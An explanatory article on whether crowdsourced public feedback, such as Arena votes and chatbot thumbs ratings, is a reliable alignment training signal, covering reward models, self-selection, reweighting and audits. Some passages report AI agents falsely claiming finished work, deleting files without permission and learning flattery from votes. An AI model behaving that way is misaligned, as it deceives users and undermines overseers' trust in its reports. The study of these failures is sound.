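# The reliability of crowdsourced public feedback as a training signal for AI alignment

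## What public feedback is and how models are trained on it

Developers of chatbots and other AI models collect people's judgements of their models' outputs and train later versions to produce more of what people judged well. Many of these judgements come from hired annotators, and others come from the public. Public feedback consists of the ratings, votes, written reactions and behaviour of people who use a deployed model and were not hired or sampled to judge it. For example, a user gives public feedback by clicking thumbs-down under a wrong answer or by asking the same question again.

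Training on public feedback is part of AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend and in their interests. Nobody has a formula for a helpful or honest answer, but most people can read two answers and choose one, and developers can train a model on those choices. It is less clear how far to trust the choices of strangers. Users decide for themselves whether to give feedback, so those who do differ from those who don't (researchers call this self-selection), and some of them are careless, joking or hostile. However, they usually asked their own question, and they have some stake in the answer.

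### The kinds of feedback

A thumbs rating is a click on one of two buttons below a response. For example, someone asks a chatbot to scale a recipe from four people to ten, sees that the quantities look right, and clicks thumbs-up. Arena, a website where the public tries out and compares AI models, collects similar ratings in its Agent Mode, where a model carries out a whole job with tools such as web search and a command line. Users can approve or disapprove at every turn, but Arena's method for ranking these agents counts only the last click for each task. If a user disapproves of the first draft and then approves of the third, Arena counts the task as a success.

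Arena is better known for the pairwise vote, in which a person picks the better of two responses to the same prompt. The site began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. It was first called Chatbot Arena, then LMArena, and has been called Arena since January 2026. A visitor types a prompt, such as a request for a wedding toast, and reads two answers side by side without knowing which models wrote them. The visitor can then vote that A wins, B wins, the two tie, or both are bad (Moondra, Lanka and colleagues, 2026, *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading*). Most of these votes come from people who chose to compare models, but since March 2026 the site has also turned 10% of its ordinary one-model chats into such comparisons, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*.

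Users also give feedback in the messages they write during a conversation, such as "this is broken" when the model returns a spreadsheet with a missing column, or "looks great". Arena searches agent sessions for these messages and marks a task as a success if praise outnumbers complaints.

User behaviour is the most plentiful kind of feedback and the hardest to interpret. A user may continue the conversation, regenerate the answer, copy the text, download a file or leave. In one week, Arena counted 160,480 agent tasks and more than 50,000 downloads. A download probably means that the user wanted the file. Regenerating is more ambiguous, since the user may dislike the first answer or only be curious about a second. A user who leaves may have finished or given up.

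Thumbs ratings and votes are explicit feedback, which users give on purpose. Developers infer implicit feedback from what users write or do next. Written reactions are mostly implicit. Someone who types "you misread the file" wants the file read properly and isn't trying to rate the response, so the developer has to infer a rating.

### From judgements to a reward model

A model in training writes far more responses than people could ever judge. Developers therefore train a second model, the reward model, to predict the judgements. It takes a prompt and a response as input and puts out a single number, a score. For pairwise votes the usual link between scores and judgements is the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

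P(A beats B) = 1/(1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

Here rA and rB are the scores of the two responses, and P is the probability that a voter prefers A. Suppose the reward model gives A a score of 1.5 and B a score of 0.5. The gap is 1 and exp(−1) is about 0.37, so P is 1/1.37, or about 73%. Equal scores give 50%, and a gap of 2 in A's favor gives about 88%.

Training uses the same formula to find scores that fit the known votes. For each vote, the error is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the response the voter picked. In the example, a vote for A gives an error of 0.31 and a vote for B gives an error of 1.31. The training program then adjusts the reward model to raise the winner's score and lower the loser's. The adjustment is larger for votes the model gave a lower probability, in proportion to 1 − P (0.27 for a vote for A and 0.73 for a vote for B). After many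 votes, the scores settle where the predicted probabilities match the votes as closely as they can. Because the reward model works from the text itself, it can also score responses nobody has voted on.

The formula uses only the difference between scores, so adding 10 to every score changes no prediction. Two excellent answers can therefore produce the same training data as two dreadful ones. Arena's fourth button, "both bad", lets voters report that both answers are poor, but the formula cannot use that vote. Moondra and colleagues drop those votes from their analysis and count a tie as half a win for each side. A thumbs rating applies to a single response, and a developer can train a reward model to predict the chance of a thumbs-up rather than using comparisons.

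Arena's public leaderboard uses the same formula to rank AI models. It fits one score to each model, whereas a reward model scores each response, and it sets the scale so that a 400-point lead means odds of 10 to 1, or a 91% chance of winning a vote. Moondra and colleagues noted that in early May only about 50 points separated first place from fiftieth. On the 400-point scale, the first-place model would win 57% of votes against the fiftieth, not the 53% they give, so a large gap in rank can mean only a small advantage in any single vote.

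In the next step, reinforcement learning, the model in training writes a response, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the model in training so that high-scoring responses become more likely. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model, because the reward model's scores are unreliable for text unlike anything people judged. Over many rounds, the model learns to produce whatever the reward model scores highly, including confidence or flattery if voters liked them. OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model in April 2025 because it flattered users.

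Some of this training already uses public votes directly. In October 2026 Arena described how it had trained image generators on 5 million pairwise votes from its users, together with a second reward that checks each image against written criteria. One of these generators, FLUX.2-dev, rose to second place on Arena's own text-to-image leaderboard. This is good evidence that training on votes helps a model win votes, but weaker evidence that the images improved in other respects, because the same public supplied both the training data and the test. The influence of public votes on language models is harder to trace. In June 2025 LMArena told its users that their preferences had already changed how models are trained and which ones companies release, but the company has an interest in telling its contributors this.

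### How it differs from paid annotation

Paid annotation is an industry with a wide range of workers. Sacra's *$100M/year Nielsen of LLMs*, a piece of investor research, describes Scale AI's managed workforce, which was paid by the task, and the firm Mercor, which charges laboratories $60 to $200 an hour for doctors, lawyers and people with doctorates. A developer who hires such people can know who they are, test them beforehand and dismiss the bad ones, but often knows almost nothing about members of the public who give feedback. *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* explains that Arena has opened its ranking code and releases a fraction of its data so that outsiders can audit the leaderboard. However, the votes that Moondra and colleagues analysed do not identify the voters, so an analyst cannot tell from those data whether a hundred votes came from a hundred people or from one.

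Annotators also typically follow written guidelines on how to weigh accuracy against tone and handle difficult cases, while users decide for themselves what "better" means. Surge AI complains of "two-second votes" that reward things like emoji, though it runs a rival leaderboard with expert graders and so has a commercial reason to object. Whether or not two seconds is typical, users can vote without reading both answers to the end.

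A developer can send the same pair of answers to five annotators and check whether they agree, but a response on a public site is usually seen only by the person who asked for it, so it gets one judgement or none. Even a site with tens of millions of votes may therefore have almost no cases in which two people judged the same response. Without such cases, nobody can tell from the votes alone how consistent the voters are.

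Arena collects a large volume of feedback. In *$100M in eight months*, published in June 2026, its co-founder and chief executive, Anastasios Angelopoulos, reported more than 82 million votes and 700 million conversations, with over 10 million visitors a month. The site had announced 3 million votes in April 2025. By October 2026 Arena was claiming tens of millions of visitors a month, as the Chinese technology outlet IT之家 reported in *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026). Arena's *Coding Index* (2026) drew on 1,064,228 agent sessions as of 22 November. The June totals amount to about one vote for every eight or nine conversations. This is not a response rate, because many conversations involved a single model and offered no vote, but most activity on the site clearly produces no vote.

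Public feedback is plentiful and cheap, but the main reason for wanting it is that users write prompts about things they need. Annotators judge answers to prompts that a laboratory chose or that they made up because the job required it. In the week that Arena analysed, writing code made up 17.5% of agent tasks, research and lookup 10.8%, planning and brainstorming 10.6%, and image or video work 10.2%. No category was close to a majority. The roughly 89,000 votes that Moondra and colleagues studied cover 116 languages. A laboratory would struggle to invent that mixture, and a model that did well only on invented tasks could fail on real ones without anybody noticing.

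Arena's prompts only partly match actual use. When Arena began to collect votes inside ordinary chats, the prompts in its data tended to be longer and harder, involved coding more often, and came after more conversation. So even on one website, people who come to compare models ask for different things from people who come to get something done. A company that runs an assistant for tax questions would do better to use feedback on its own assistant than Arena's.

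### What a judgement measures

How useful a set of judgements is depends on its reliability and validity. Judgements are reliable if they agree when repeated, either by different people or by the same person on another day. They are valid if they measure the quality one cares about. Judgements can be reliable without being valid, which is more dangerous when there are many of them.

More votes average out random errors, but they leave a shared bias in place and make it look like a firm finding. Arena found that, in the contests it inserted into ordinary chats, voters favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the model they had just been talking to. It corrected for both biases by adding terms to the Bradley–Terry formula. For position, the gap rA − rB might become rA − rB + b, where A is on the left and b is the advantage of being there. If b were 0.1, a figure chosen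 only for illustration, two equally good answers would split the votes 52.5 to 47.5. With 100 votes, chance alone moves the result by about 5 percentage points, so the bias would go unnoticed. With 10,000 votes, chance moves it by only half a point, so the left-hand answer would look like the clear winner. Arena could correct for position because it knows which answer was on which side, but it is much harder to know whether formatting swayed a voter.

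Implicit feedback can go wrong in the same way. Arena's steerability score at first measured how often an agent fixed a mistake right after a user corrected it. An agent therefore had more chances to pass if it made more mistakes, and it got no credit for doing the job right the first time. Even perfectly consistent data would not have helped, because the score measured the wrong thing. In September 2026, Arena changed the definition so that the score covers every turn that can be judged and gives credit for work that needed no correction.

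Validity also depends on which quality the developer wants to measure. Suppose a student asks for an essay on the origins of the First World War, gets a fluent one and clicks thumbs-up. The click is decent evidence that the student liked the essay at that moment, but poor evidence that the essay is correct. The essay may give the wrong month for the assassination at Sarajevo, and the student, who asked because they did not know the subject, could not catch the error. The click doesn't measure lasting benefit either, since by the time of the exam the student may wish they had written the essay themselves. It also leaves out the interests of others, here the teacher and the classmates who did their own work, because they did not rate the essay.

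Users can sometimes judge correctness well, for instance by running code. When they cannot, someone has to check separately. In July 2026, Arena launched a leaderboard that ranks models by the factual accuracy of their answers as well as by preference. Measuring lasting benefit would require asking people again later, which a button under an answer does not do.

When a request would harm other people, user feedback can reward a model for the wrong response. *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* (凤凰网科技, 2026) describes a safety ranking that Arena published on 3 December 2026. From 180,000 real conversations, Arena selected 735 requests that a model ought to refuse, concerning cyberattacks, fraud and invasions of privacy. It ran each request five times on 15 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. On average, the models complied in about 15% of runs. Arena used other AI models to grade the responses.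 The people who made the requests would have been unsuitable graders, because a fraudster who gets a working script is satisfied with the response.

Approval also fails when the agent misleads the person judging it. In June 2026 Arena noticed that agents sometimes leave part of a job undone and present the result as complete. Users who believe the claim have good reason to click approve. On 8 October the company added an Alignment Index, which compares 27 models across 90,000 real agent sessions on three kinds of misbehaviour: unauthorised actions, statements attributed to the wrong source, and false claims to have finished. The failures it reported in leading models included deleting files without permission and claiming to have made checks that they never made.

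## Who gives feedback and how to correct for who does not

A rating reaches a developer only if somebody uses the product, notices the feedback button and decides to press it. People drop out at every stage, and not at random, so the ratings can misrepresent users even if every one of them is honest. The response propensity is the probability that a given user leaves feedback in a given situation. A developer can easily measure its average, but not how it differs between happy and unhappy users, because users who leave no feedback haven't said how they felt.

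For *Constraining Participation*, Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024) surveyed 526 ChatGPT users in May 2023, six months after the chatbot's release. Only about one American adult in six or seven had tried it by then. ChatGPT shows its feedback buttons only to people who have typed a prompt, so a teacher who marks chatbot-written essays but doesn't use the chatbot can't give feedback through them.

Among the 78 respondents who explained why they had never used the feedback buttons, 27 hadn't known the buttons existed, 21 lacked the time or interest, 17 were satisfied and saw no need, and one was dissatisfied but thought feedback would change nothing. Satisfied users may therefore be less likely to give feedback than dissatisfied ones, though the sample is small.

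Although 84% of the survey's sample had given feedback, this figure can't be used to estimate what fraction of all users do, because the researchers sought out such people on forums and with screening questions. When Meta released its BlenderBot 3 chatbot to the public in 2022, users rated only a small fraction of its messages. Cooper and Zafiroglu also found that daily users of ChatGPT were more likely to click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and that people with earlier experience of AI tools were more likely to write comments, though both associations were weak.

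The timing of feedback also matters. Ratings tend to cluster at the end of chats, and a user who gives up halfway may leave without rating anything. Someone who rates a recipe before cooking it doesn't yet know how it will turn out, and ChatGPT's form did not let users change feedback after submitting it.

### Motives and the design of the form

People's reasons for giving feedback affect what they report. Cooper and Zafiroglu asked the 152 respondents who had written comments through ChatGPT's form why they had last done so. Each motive a respondent ticked earned one point, and the main motive earned two. A wish to contribute to AI development scored 159, comments on a particular use 94, technical problems 74 and ideas for new features 73. Social or ethical concerns scored only 32. These respondents mostly wanted to help or to report a fault, but they had all taken the trouble to write,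 and someone who just clicks thumbs-down in anger may have no such purpose.

Other people take part out of curiosity or for fun. The Moral Machine is a website that asks visitors whom a driverless car should kill when it can't save everyone. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) calls it a "serious game". After 13 dilemmas, visitors saw how their choices compared with everyone else's and could share the result with friends. According to Awad and Dsouza's *Inside the Moral Machine*, the site crashed half an hour after its launch, and people filmed themselves playing it for reaction videos. Its entertainment value attracted millions of people whom no university could have afforded to recruit. However, people who play for an audience may choose answers to get a laugh instead of giving their real views.

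The design of the form also affects what users report. In May 2023, clicking either of ChatGPT's thumbs opened a text box with tick boxes for whether the answer was helpful, honest and harmless. A year later, users who clicked thumbs-down saw a set of ready-made categories instead. These make complaints easier to count, but a user whose complaint isn't listed may pick the nearest category or give up. Cooper and Zafiroglu argue that the design encourages quick, individual comments about performance and leaves no room for users to discuss a problem or complain as a group. OpenAI had asked for reports of risks and harms when it launched ChatGPT, and had run a competition for them with prizes of $500 in credits, but few respondents wrote about risks or harms.

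It is hard to say how much of this the form caused, because the survey didn't compare ChatGPT's form with a different one. People who use a chatbot to draft emails may also care more about the emails than about ethics. But the design clearly gives non-users and groups no way to send feedback.

*Learning New Skills after Deployment* (Xu, Ung et al., 2022) gives a better idea of what a longer form can add. Hired crowdworkers talked to chatbots that could search the web. After every response, they had to say whether it was satisfactory and, if not, what was wrong: the search query, the use of the search results, or something else. This requirement prevented self-selection from one message to the next. In the first round of training data, the workers marked 52% of 38,523 responses as good. Training on the detailed diagnoses improved the chatbots more than training on judgements of the final response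 alone.

Volunteers are unlikely to fill in such a form after each message. In Cooper and Zafiroglu's survey, 76% of respondents had clicked a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, but only 29% had written a comment. Each extra question gives the developer more information about the people who answer it, but probably means that fewer people answer.

### How sincere ratings can rank models wrongly

Suppose a share p of users are satisfied with a model. Satisfied users respond with propensity s₁ and dissatisfied users with propensity s₀. Every satisfied respondent clicks thumbs-up and every dissatisfied one clicks thumbs-down. Positive ratings then come from a share p·s₁ of all users, and negative ratings from a share (1 − p)·s₀. The share of ratings that are positive is therefore

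observed positive share = p·s₁ / (p·s₁ + (1 − p)·s₀)

If s₁ and s₀ are equal, they cancel and the observed share is p. Otherwise the observed share differs from p, and a worse model can look better. The following example uses invented numbers, with 10,000 users for each model.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied users | 8,000 (80%) | 7,500 (75%) |
| Positive ratings | 160 (2% respond) | 300 (4% respond) |
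| Dissatisfied users | 2,000 (20%) | 2,500 (25%) |
| Negative ratings | 120 (6% respond) | 150 (6% respond) |
| Observed positive share | 57% | 67% |

Model A satisfies more people, but model B gets better ratings because B's satisfied users are more willing than A's to give feedback. This happens even though all the raters are honest and careful.

The formula is easier to reason with in odds, meaning the number of positive cases for each negative one:

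observed odds = true odds × s₁/s₀

Model A has four satisfied users for every dissatisfied one, but its satisfied users respond only a third as often, so its observed odds are 4 to 3. Model B has three satisfied users for every dissatisfied one, and its satisfied users respond two-thirds as often, so its observed odds are 2 to 1 and it wrongly ranks above A. The distortion depends only on the ratio of the two response rates. If that ratio were a third for both models, both ratings would be too low but the order would be right. The order would still reverse if the share of B's satisfied users who respond rose from 2% to only 2.7%, instead of doubling.

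Small changes to a product could easily change who gives feedback. For example, one model might end its answers with "Did that help?", or the developer might have moved the feedback button next to the download link, which people use when they have got what they wanted. Comparing two models in the same interface during the same week removes some of these differences, but not those caused by how each model writes.

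As with the left-hand bias on Arena, more data doesn't help. Model A's share settles at 57% however many ratings arrive.

The ratings alone put only wide bounds on p. Of model A's 10,000 users, 9,720 gave no rating, so the share of satisfied users could be anywhere from 1.6%, if all of them were dissatisfied, to 98.8%, if all of them were satisfied. To narrow that range, the developer has to assume something about the silent users. Suppose it assumes that dissatisfied users are one to three times as likely to respond as satisfied ones. Model A's true share is then between 57% and 80%, and model B's is between 67% and 86%. The ranges overlap, so these ratings don't justify choosing B.

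A reward model trained on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings has the same fault, because it learns the share of raters who give a response a thumbs-up rather than the share of readers who are satisfied with it. It will therefore give higher scores to responses that prompt satisfied users to click thumbs-up.

### Asking at random and weighting the answers

A developer can choose conversations at random, say one in 200, and ask the user for a rating, so feedback no longer depends on who notices the button or looks for it. People can still ignore the request, so the formula still applies, but with much higher propensities. Suppose 60% of dissatisfied users answer for either model, along with 50% of A's satisfied users and 52% of B's. B's satisfied users are still 2 percentage points more willing than A's, as before, but A's ratings are now 77% positive and B's are 72% positive. These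 figures are close to the truth and rank the models correctly. The worst case also improves, because only 48% of A's users are now silent and the true share of satisfied users must therefore lie between 40% and 88%.

Those response rates are optimistic, and the method depends on them. If only 3% of the people asked reply, the developer has nearly the same selection problem as before. Requests also interrupt people, and some will click anything to close the box, which adds noise to the data. To check whether the people who didn't reply differ from those who did, the developer can try a random sample of them again, by email or with a small payment. If they are less satisfied than the people who replied at once, the developer can estimate the gap and correct for it. Arena takes a step in this direction by turning a tenth of its ordinary chats into comparisons, which reaches people who had not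 come to vote.

If the developer knew each user's response propensity s, it could undo the distortion by weighting each rating by 1/s, a method called inverse-propensity weighting. Each of model A's 160 positive ratings would then stand for 50 satisfied users, and each of its 120 negative ratings for about 17 dissatisfied ones. This recovers the totals of 8,000 satisfied and 2,000 dissatisfied users, or 80% satisfaction.

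In practice, the developer has to estimate propensities from observable data, such as how often someone uses the product or how long the chat was. The method then works only if satisfied and dissatisfied users who look alike on those measures are equally likely to respond. This condition fails in the example because satisfaction itself changes the chance of a click. A random request also helps with this problem, because it gives the developer a group in which to estimate how satisfaction and response are related.

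Weighting also reduces precision. Suppose 9,000 frequent users respond at a rate of 10% and 10,000 occasional users at 1%, giving 900 and 100 ratings. Each rating from a frequent user must then count for 10 people and each from an occasional user for 100, so one careless click by an occasional user distorts the result as much as ten by frequent users. A standard approximation for the effective sample size is the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. Here that is 19,000²/1,090,000, or about 331, so the 1,000 ratings are about as precise as 331 equally weighted ones.

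### Reweighting by known traits

Developers who can't estimate propensities can at least make their respondents resemble the population in traits such as age and sex. The Moral Machine is a good test of this because its sample was entirely self-selected and very large, with 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. About 70% of the participants were men, and most were university-educated and in their twenties and thirties.

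Awad and colleagues used census data to reweight the answers of American participants who had filled in a survey about themselves. They divided people into 300 cells by age, gender, income and education, and weighted each answer by the cell's share of the population divided by its share of the sample. For example, if a cell held 4% of participants but 1% of Americans, each answer from it would get a weight of one quarter. They dropped the 20 cells that had no participants, which together covered less than 4% of the census data. Reweighting barely changed the results, except for the preference for sparing pedestrians over passengers. The five strongest preferences, which include sparing humans over pets and the young over the old, kept their order.

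This is good evidence that the surplus of young men did not produce the American results, but it doesn't rule out an effect from whatever draws people to the game. The method assumes that participants in a cell resemble the non-participants in it, which Awad and colleagues call a strong assumption. A woman of sixty who seeks out a game about driverless cars may not think like other women of sixty. The same limit applies to the two models above. If dissatisfied people of every age and sex respond more readily than satisfied ones, model B still leads after reweighting by age and sex.

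Awad and colleagues did not reweight their main results. They treated participants as a sample of the "population of interest", meaning technically minded people who are likely to buy driverless cars first. That describes the participants fairly, but it is a weak reason to let them decide how the cars should behave, since a driverless car can also hit people who would never buy one. A company faces the same choice when it weights feedback towards its current customers, the customers it hopes to win or everybody its model affects.

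The researchers also pointed out that people in countries culturally closer to the United States gave answers closer to American ones (a correlation of 0.49), which makes it unlikely that the answers were mostly noise. This correlation can't rule out a bias that all the volunteers shared, because a bias that shifted answers the same way everywhere would leave the differences between countries intact. Awad and colleagues warned policymakers not to treat the data as conclusive evidence of what societies want.

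Reweighting even a perfect sample could not have recovered an answer that the game didn't allow. Visitors had to choose which group to spare and couldn't choose to treat both equally. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, argue that this format produced the apparent preference for treating people unequally. When they added the missing option, about 80% of participants said that cars should treat the lives of children and elderly people equally. The two studies are hard to compare directly because their measures and analysis differ.

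### When a few people give most of the feedback

People who give feedback give very unequal amounts of it. The best figures come from volunteer science. Sauermann and Franzoni, in *Crowd science user contribution patterns and their implications*, followed 100,386 people through the first 180 days of seven projects on Zooniverse, a website where volunteers do jobs such as classifying galaxies and transcribing old ships' logs. The most active tenth did 79% of the work on average, and between 71% and 88% in individual projects. About 73% of volunteers never came back after their first day, and this group did 15% of the work. Haklay (2016), in *Why is participation inequality important?*, notes that this pattern, sometimes called the 90-9-1 rule, has persisted for twenty years, online and offline, and expects it in new projects.

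Chatbot ratings may not follow exactly the same curve, because people classify galaxies as a hobby but click a thumb while doing something else. If the curve is at all similar, though, a reward model trained on a million clicks may mostly reflect the tastes of a few thousand people.

The simplest remedy is to cap how much each person can contribute. Suppose 1,000 people give 10,000 ratings, the top 100 give 7,900 of them, and nobody else gives more than five. If the developer keeps at most five ratings per person, the top group's share falls from 79% to 19%, but 7,400 ratings are discarded. The developer can keep every rating by averaging each person's ratings and giving each person equal weight, although someone who gave one rating then counts as much as someone who gave a hundred.

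Equal weight per person isn't always right. Frequent raters may also be frequent users, and a developer who wants the average conversation to go well has some reason to count them more. Practised contributors may also be better at rating. On Zooniverse, the most active volunteers started no faster than the rest but sped up over later visits, though this doesn't show that they became more accurate. Capping each person's ratings also requires the developer to know which ratings came from the same person.

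Awad and colleagues repeated their analysis using only each visitor's first complete session. The preferences pointed the same way and had about the same strength, so repeat players had not driven the results. Like any cap on how much each person contributes, this check rebalances the people who took part but does not account for those who didn't.

### Recruiting a panel

A developer can instead choose whom to ask. The best-documented attempt is *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024). At the end of 2023, the researchers collected data from 1,500 people, born in 75 countries, whom they recruited through the survey-work platform Prolific. The United Kingdom and United States groups matched census figures for age, ethnicity and gender. For the rest of the world, the researchers ran 33 separate national studies with quotas, so that the countries with the most Prolific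 workers wouldn't dominate.

Participants first described themselves and how they wanted an AI model to behave. Each then held about six conversations: two on anything they liked, two on something that mattered to their values and two on something controversial. Up to four of 21 models answered the opening prompt. The participant rated each answer on a slider from "terrible" to "perfect" and continued with the model they had rated highest. This produced 8,011 conversations and 68,371 rated responses, each linked to the participant's profile. Participants earned £9 an hour and took 70 minutes on average, so paying them cost roughly £16,000 in total.

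Model rankings depended on who gave the feedback. Compared with the overall ranking, Google's PaLM 2 fell four places among participants in the United States, a small LLaMA model fell seven places in Asia, and a small Mistral model rose seven in Africa. Some of this may be noise, since Kirk and colleagues also found that random samples of 100 people disagreed considerably about which of the top ten models was best. Rankings also varied by topic. Zephyr, a small open model, did well in controversial conversations and poorly in unguided ones, while Claude 2 did the reverse.

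The researchers also applied their ranking method to votes from Arena. OpenAI's GPT models did significantly worse in PRISM than on Arena, and Zephyr did significantly better. Self-selection is one possible explanation, but the two projects differed in other ways. Arena's visitors asked more about coding and other practical tasks, PRISM's participants had a different incentive to take part, and PRISM told its models to keep answers to 50 words or fewer. The comparison shows that a ranking from one public may not hold for another, but it doesn't show which of these differences is responsible.

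Kirk and colleagues also simulated what happens when a small group chooses a model for everybody. They drew groups from the national samples and measured how well the whole sample liked each group's favourite model. Groups of 10 picked worse models than groups of 100. Groups of 100 American men picked models that suited the American sample less well than those picked by 100 people drawn from all of it. Groups of 100 white Americans did slightly better than mixed groups by the average rating, but non-white participants were worse off, which the average alone would not show. Even the most popular model would have been the first choice of only 45% of Americans who saw it beside three others.

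A panel reduces self-selection but does not eliminate it. PRISM's participants all spoke English and had signed up to take online surveys for money, and the sample was still disproportionately white, Western and educated. They were also paid to talk to the models. A developer can therefore learn a lot from a panel about whose tastes its public feedback leaves out, but a panel is a poor source of the real problems that users bring.

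Later panels are larger. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) describes Community Alignment, a Meta dataset of 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 paid annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Two thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. A subset of 2,215 annotators is balanced by age, gender and ethnicity within each country. The annotators went through training and attention tests and earned $28 to $90 an hour, at least twice what PRISM paid. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can measure how far they agree, which public feedback seldom allows.

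Zhang and colleagues also worked on the options that people choose from, which is where the Moral Machine had gone wrong. Four answers drawn from the same model tend to express the same values. On average, only 15% of such sets contained an answer that leaned towards traditional or religious values, although a survey of 15,000 people in the five countries found many who preferred them. When the researchers asked a model to write four answers representing diverse values, the figure rose to 60%. Without that step, even a perfectly representative panel has to choose among similar answers, whether or not any of them reflects its members' values.

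*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, October 2026) compares self-selected voters on Arena with recruited annotators in Community Alignment. The study used an AI grader to measure how strongly responses agreed with claims that users had made. It then calculated the share of comparisons in which people preferred the more agreeable response, minus the share in which they preferred the less agreeable one. The margin was 8.6 percentage points on Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment. For false claims about moral or personal matters, where agreement does the most harm, it was 23.4 points on Arena and minus 2.3 in Community Alignment, meaning that the recruited annotators slightly preferred the less agreeable response.

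Self-selection may explain part of this gap, but hiring people is evidently not enough to remove a taste for agreement. Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, which holds the judgements of hired crowdworkers, had the largest overall margin of the three, at 10.6 points. Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that the datasets also differ in their prompts and in what they asked people to judge, since Arena's voters choose what they personally like while Community Alignment's annotators may think more about values. Researchers would have to show volunteers and a sampled panel the same pairs of responses and ask them the same question to find out how much depends on who answers.

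## Checking what a rating measures

Even if every user rated every answer, a developer wouldn't know whether the ratings reflected accuracy or only a confident tone. The most direct way to find out is a relabelling audit, in which independent judges rate a sample of responses that users have already rated, and the developer compares the two sets of ratings.

### Running a relabelling audit

The developer starts by drawing separate random samples of liked, disliked and unrated responses. The unrated ones show how good an ordinary response is. If judges approve of 90% of liked responses and 88% of unrated ones, likes carry almost no information about quality. The samples need to be separate because ratings are rare. If users dislike 2% of responses, a single random sample of 1,000 would contain only about 20 disliked ones.

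The judges see the conversation and the response, but not the user's rating or the name of the model. A judge who knows the user clicked thumbs-down will look for a fault and probably find one. Several judges rate each response independently, so the developer can take the majority verdict and measure how often the judges agree. About 1,500 responses in each group give a margin of error of at most 2.5 percentage points, and 400 give a margin of 5.

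What the audit tests depends on the question its judges are asked. If they say whether they like a response, comparing their answers with users' ratings shows whether users share their taste. Testing whether ratings track accuracy takes much longer, because the judges have to look up every factual claim.

Hired judges make mistakes too, so measuring users against them can make users look less accurate than they are. Suppose that users judge 90% of responses correctly, that a hired judge does too, and that their mistakes are independent. They agree when both are right (81% of cases) or both are wrong (1%), so they agree 82% of the time. A developer who treated the judge as infallible would conclude that users are wrong 18% of the time, almost twice the real figure. The majority of three such judges is right 97% of the time and agrees with users 88% of the time, so the developer would still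 estimate the users' error rate at 12% instead of 10%.

Shared mistakes distort the result in the other direction. If both the user and the judges believe a fluent falsehood, the audit counts their ratings as agreement. Judges also lack information that the user had. For example, a judge reading the transcript doesn't know what the user meant by "the usual format."

### Likes and complaints about BlenderBot 3

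*Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2023) describes an unusually thorough audit that resulted from Meta's public release of BlenderBot 3 in August 2022. The figures are dated, because the chatbot was far weaker than today's models and its users, all adults in the United States, mostly chatted with it instead of giving it tasks.

Between 5 August and 17 November, 31% of users clicked at least one thumbs-up or thumbs-down. They liked about 2.3% of the bot's messages and disliked about 2.2%. After a thumbs-down, a user could say whether the message was off topic, nonsensical, inappropriate or bad in some other way.

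About 30% of participants held adversarial or toxic conversations, in which they tried to trick the bot or sent it offensive messages. Xu and colleagues counted a conversation as adversarial if Meta's safety classifier, a program that detects offensive text, flagged more than 5% of its messages. By that rule, 60,128 of the 227,637 conversations (26%) were adversarial. The researchers admit that the cut-off is fairly arbitrary, but hired crowdworkers did judge more of the users' own messages inappropriate in adversarial conversations (23%) than in the rest (5%).

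For the audit, three crowdworkers judged each sampled message from the bot, and the majority decided whether it was good. The table gives their verdicts as shares and as odds.

| User's rating | Share good | Odds of good | Compared with unrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.5% | 4.7 | |
| Liked | 89.7% | 8.7 | 1.8 times higher |
| Disliked, other reason | 70.5% | 2.4 | 2 times lower |
| Disliked, nonsensical | 53.2% | 1.1 | 4 times lower |
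| Disliked, inappropriate | 45.8% | 0.8 | 6 times lower |
| Disliked, off topic | 38.4% | 0.6 | 8 times lower |

Both likes and dislikes carried information, but a dislike with a specific reason carried much more than a like. A like added little because most messages were already good. Among dislikes, a complaint that the bot was off topic was much stronger evidence than one filed under "other".

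However, a dislike was a poor label for any single message. Crowdworkers approved of about 49% of disliked messages, after weighting the four kinds of complaint by how often users made them. This matters because Meta later trained a successor, BlenderBot 3x, partly on this feedback.

The audit can't show who was right in those cases. Xu and colleagues take the disagreement as a sign that conversation is hard to judge. Some users were probably careless, but others will have noticed that the bot missed their point, which crowdworkers outside the conversation could overlook. The crowdworkers also rated about one in ten liked messages as bad, and some users may have liked those messages because they found them funny.

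Feedback from adversarial conversations was mostly sincere. If hostile users had clicked at random, a complaint would not have changed the odds that a message was good, and if they had lied systematically, it would have raised them. Instead, an "off topic" complaint lowered the odds about sixfold in adversarial conversations and ninefold in others. A "nonsensical" complaint lowered them by a factor of 3.5 in adversarial conversations and 4.7 in others.

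Likes were less trustworthy. A like doubled the odds that the crowdworkers would approve in ordinary conversations, but multiplied them by only 1.3 in adversarial ones. A user who goads a bot into saying something rude may well click "like" when it works. Discarding every adversarial conversation would lose a lot of honest complaints, so it makes more sense to filter out individual users whose ratings are unreliable.

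### How often Arena's voters agree with experts

*Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), Arena's founding paper, audited users' pairwise votes by having experts judge a sample of the contests again. The sample included 160 random contests between GPT-4-Turbo, then one of the best models, and the much weaker Llama-2-13B, and another 160 between GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo. Two experts, both graduate students at Berkeley, chose the better answer in each contest without knowing which model had written it. They checked facts with a search engine and spent three to five minutes on each contest.

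| | Against Llama-2-13B | Against GPT-3.5-Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Voters agree with expert 1 | 72.8% | 73.8% |
| Voters agree with expert 2 | 77.8% | 83.1% |
| The experts agree with each other | 89.8% | 79.4% |
| GPT-4-Turbo's win rate among voters | 81.2% | 76.3% |
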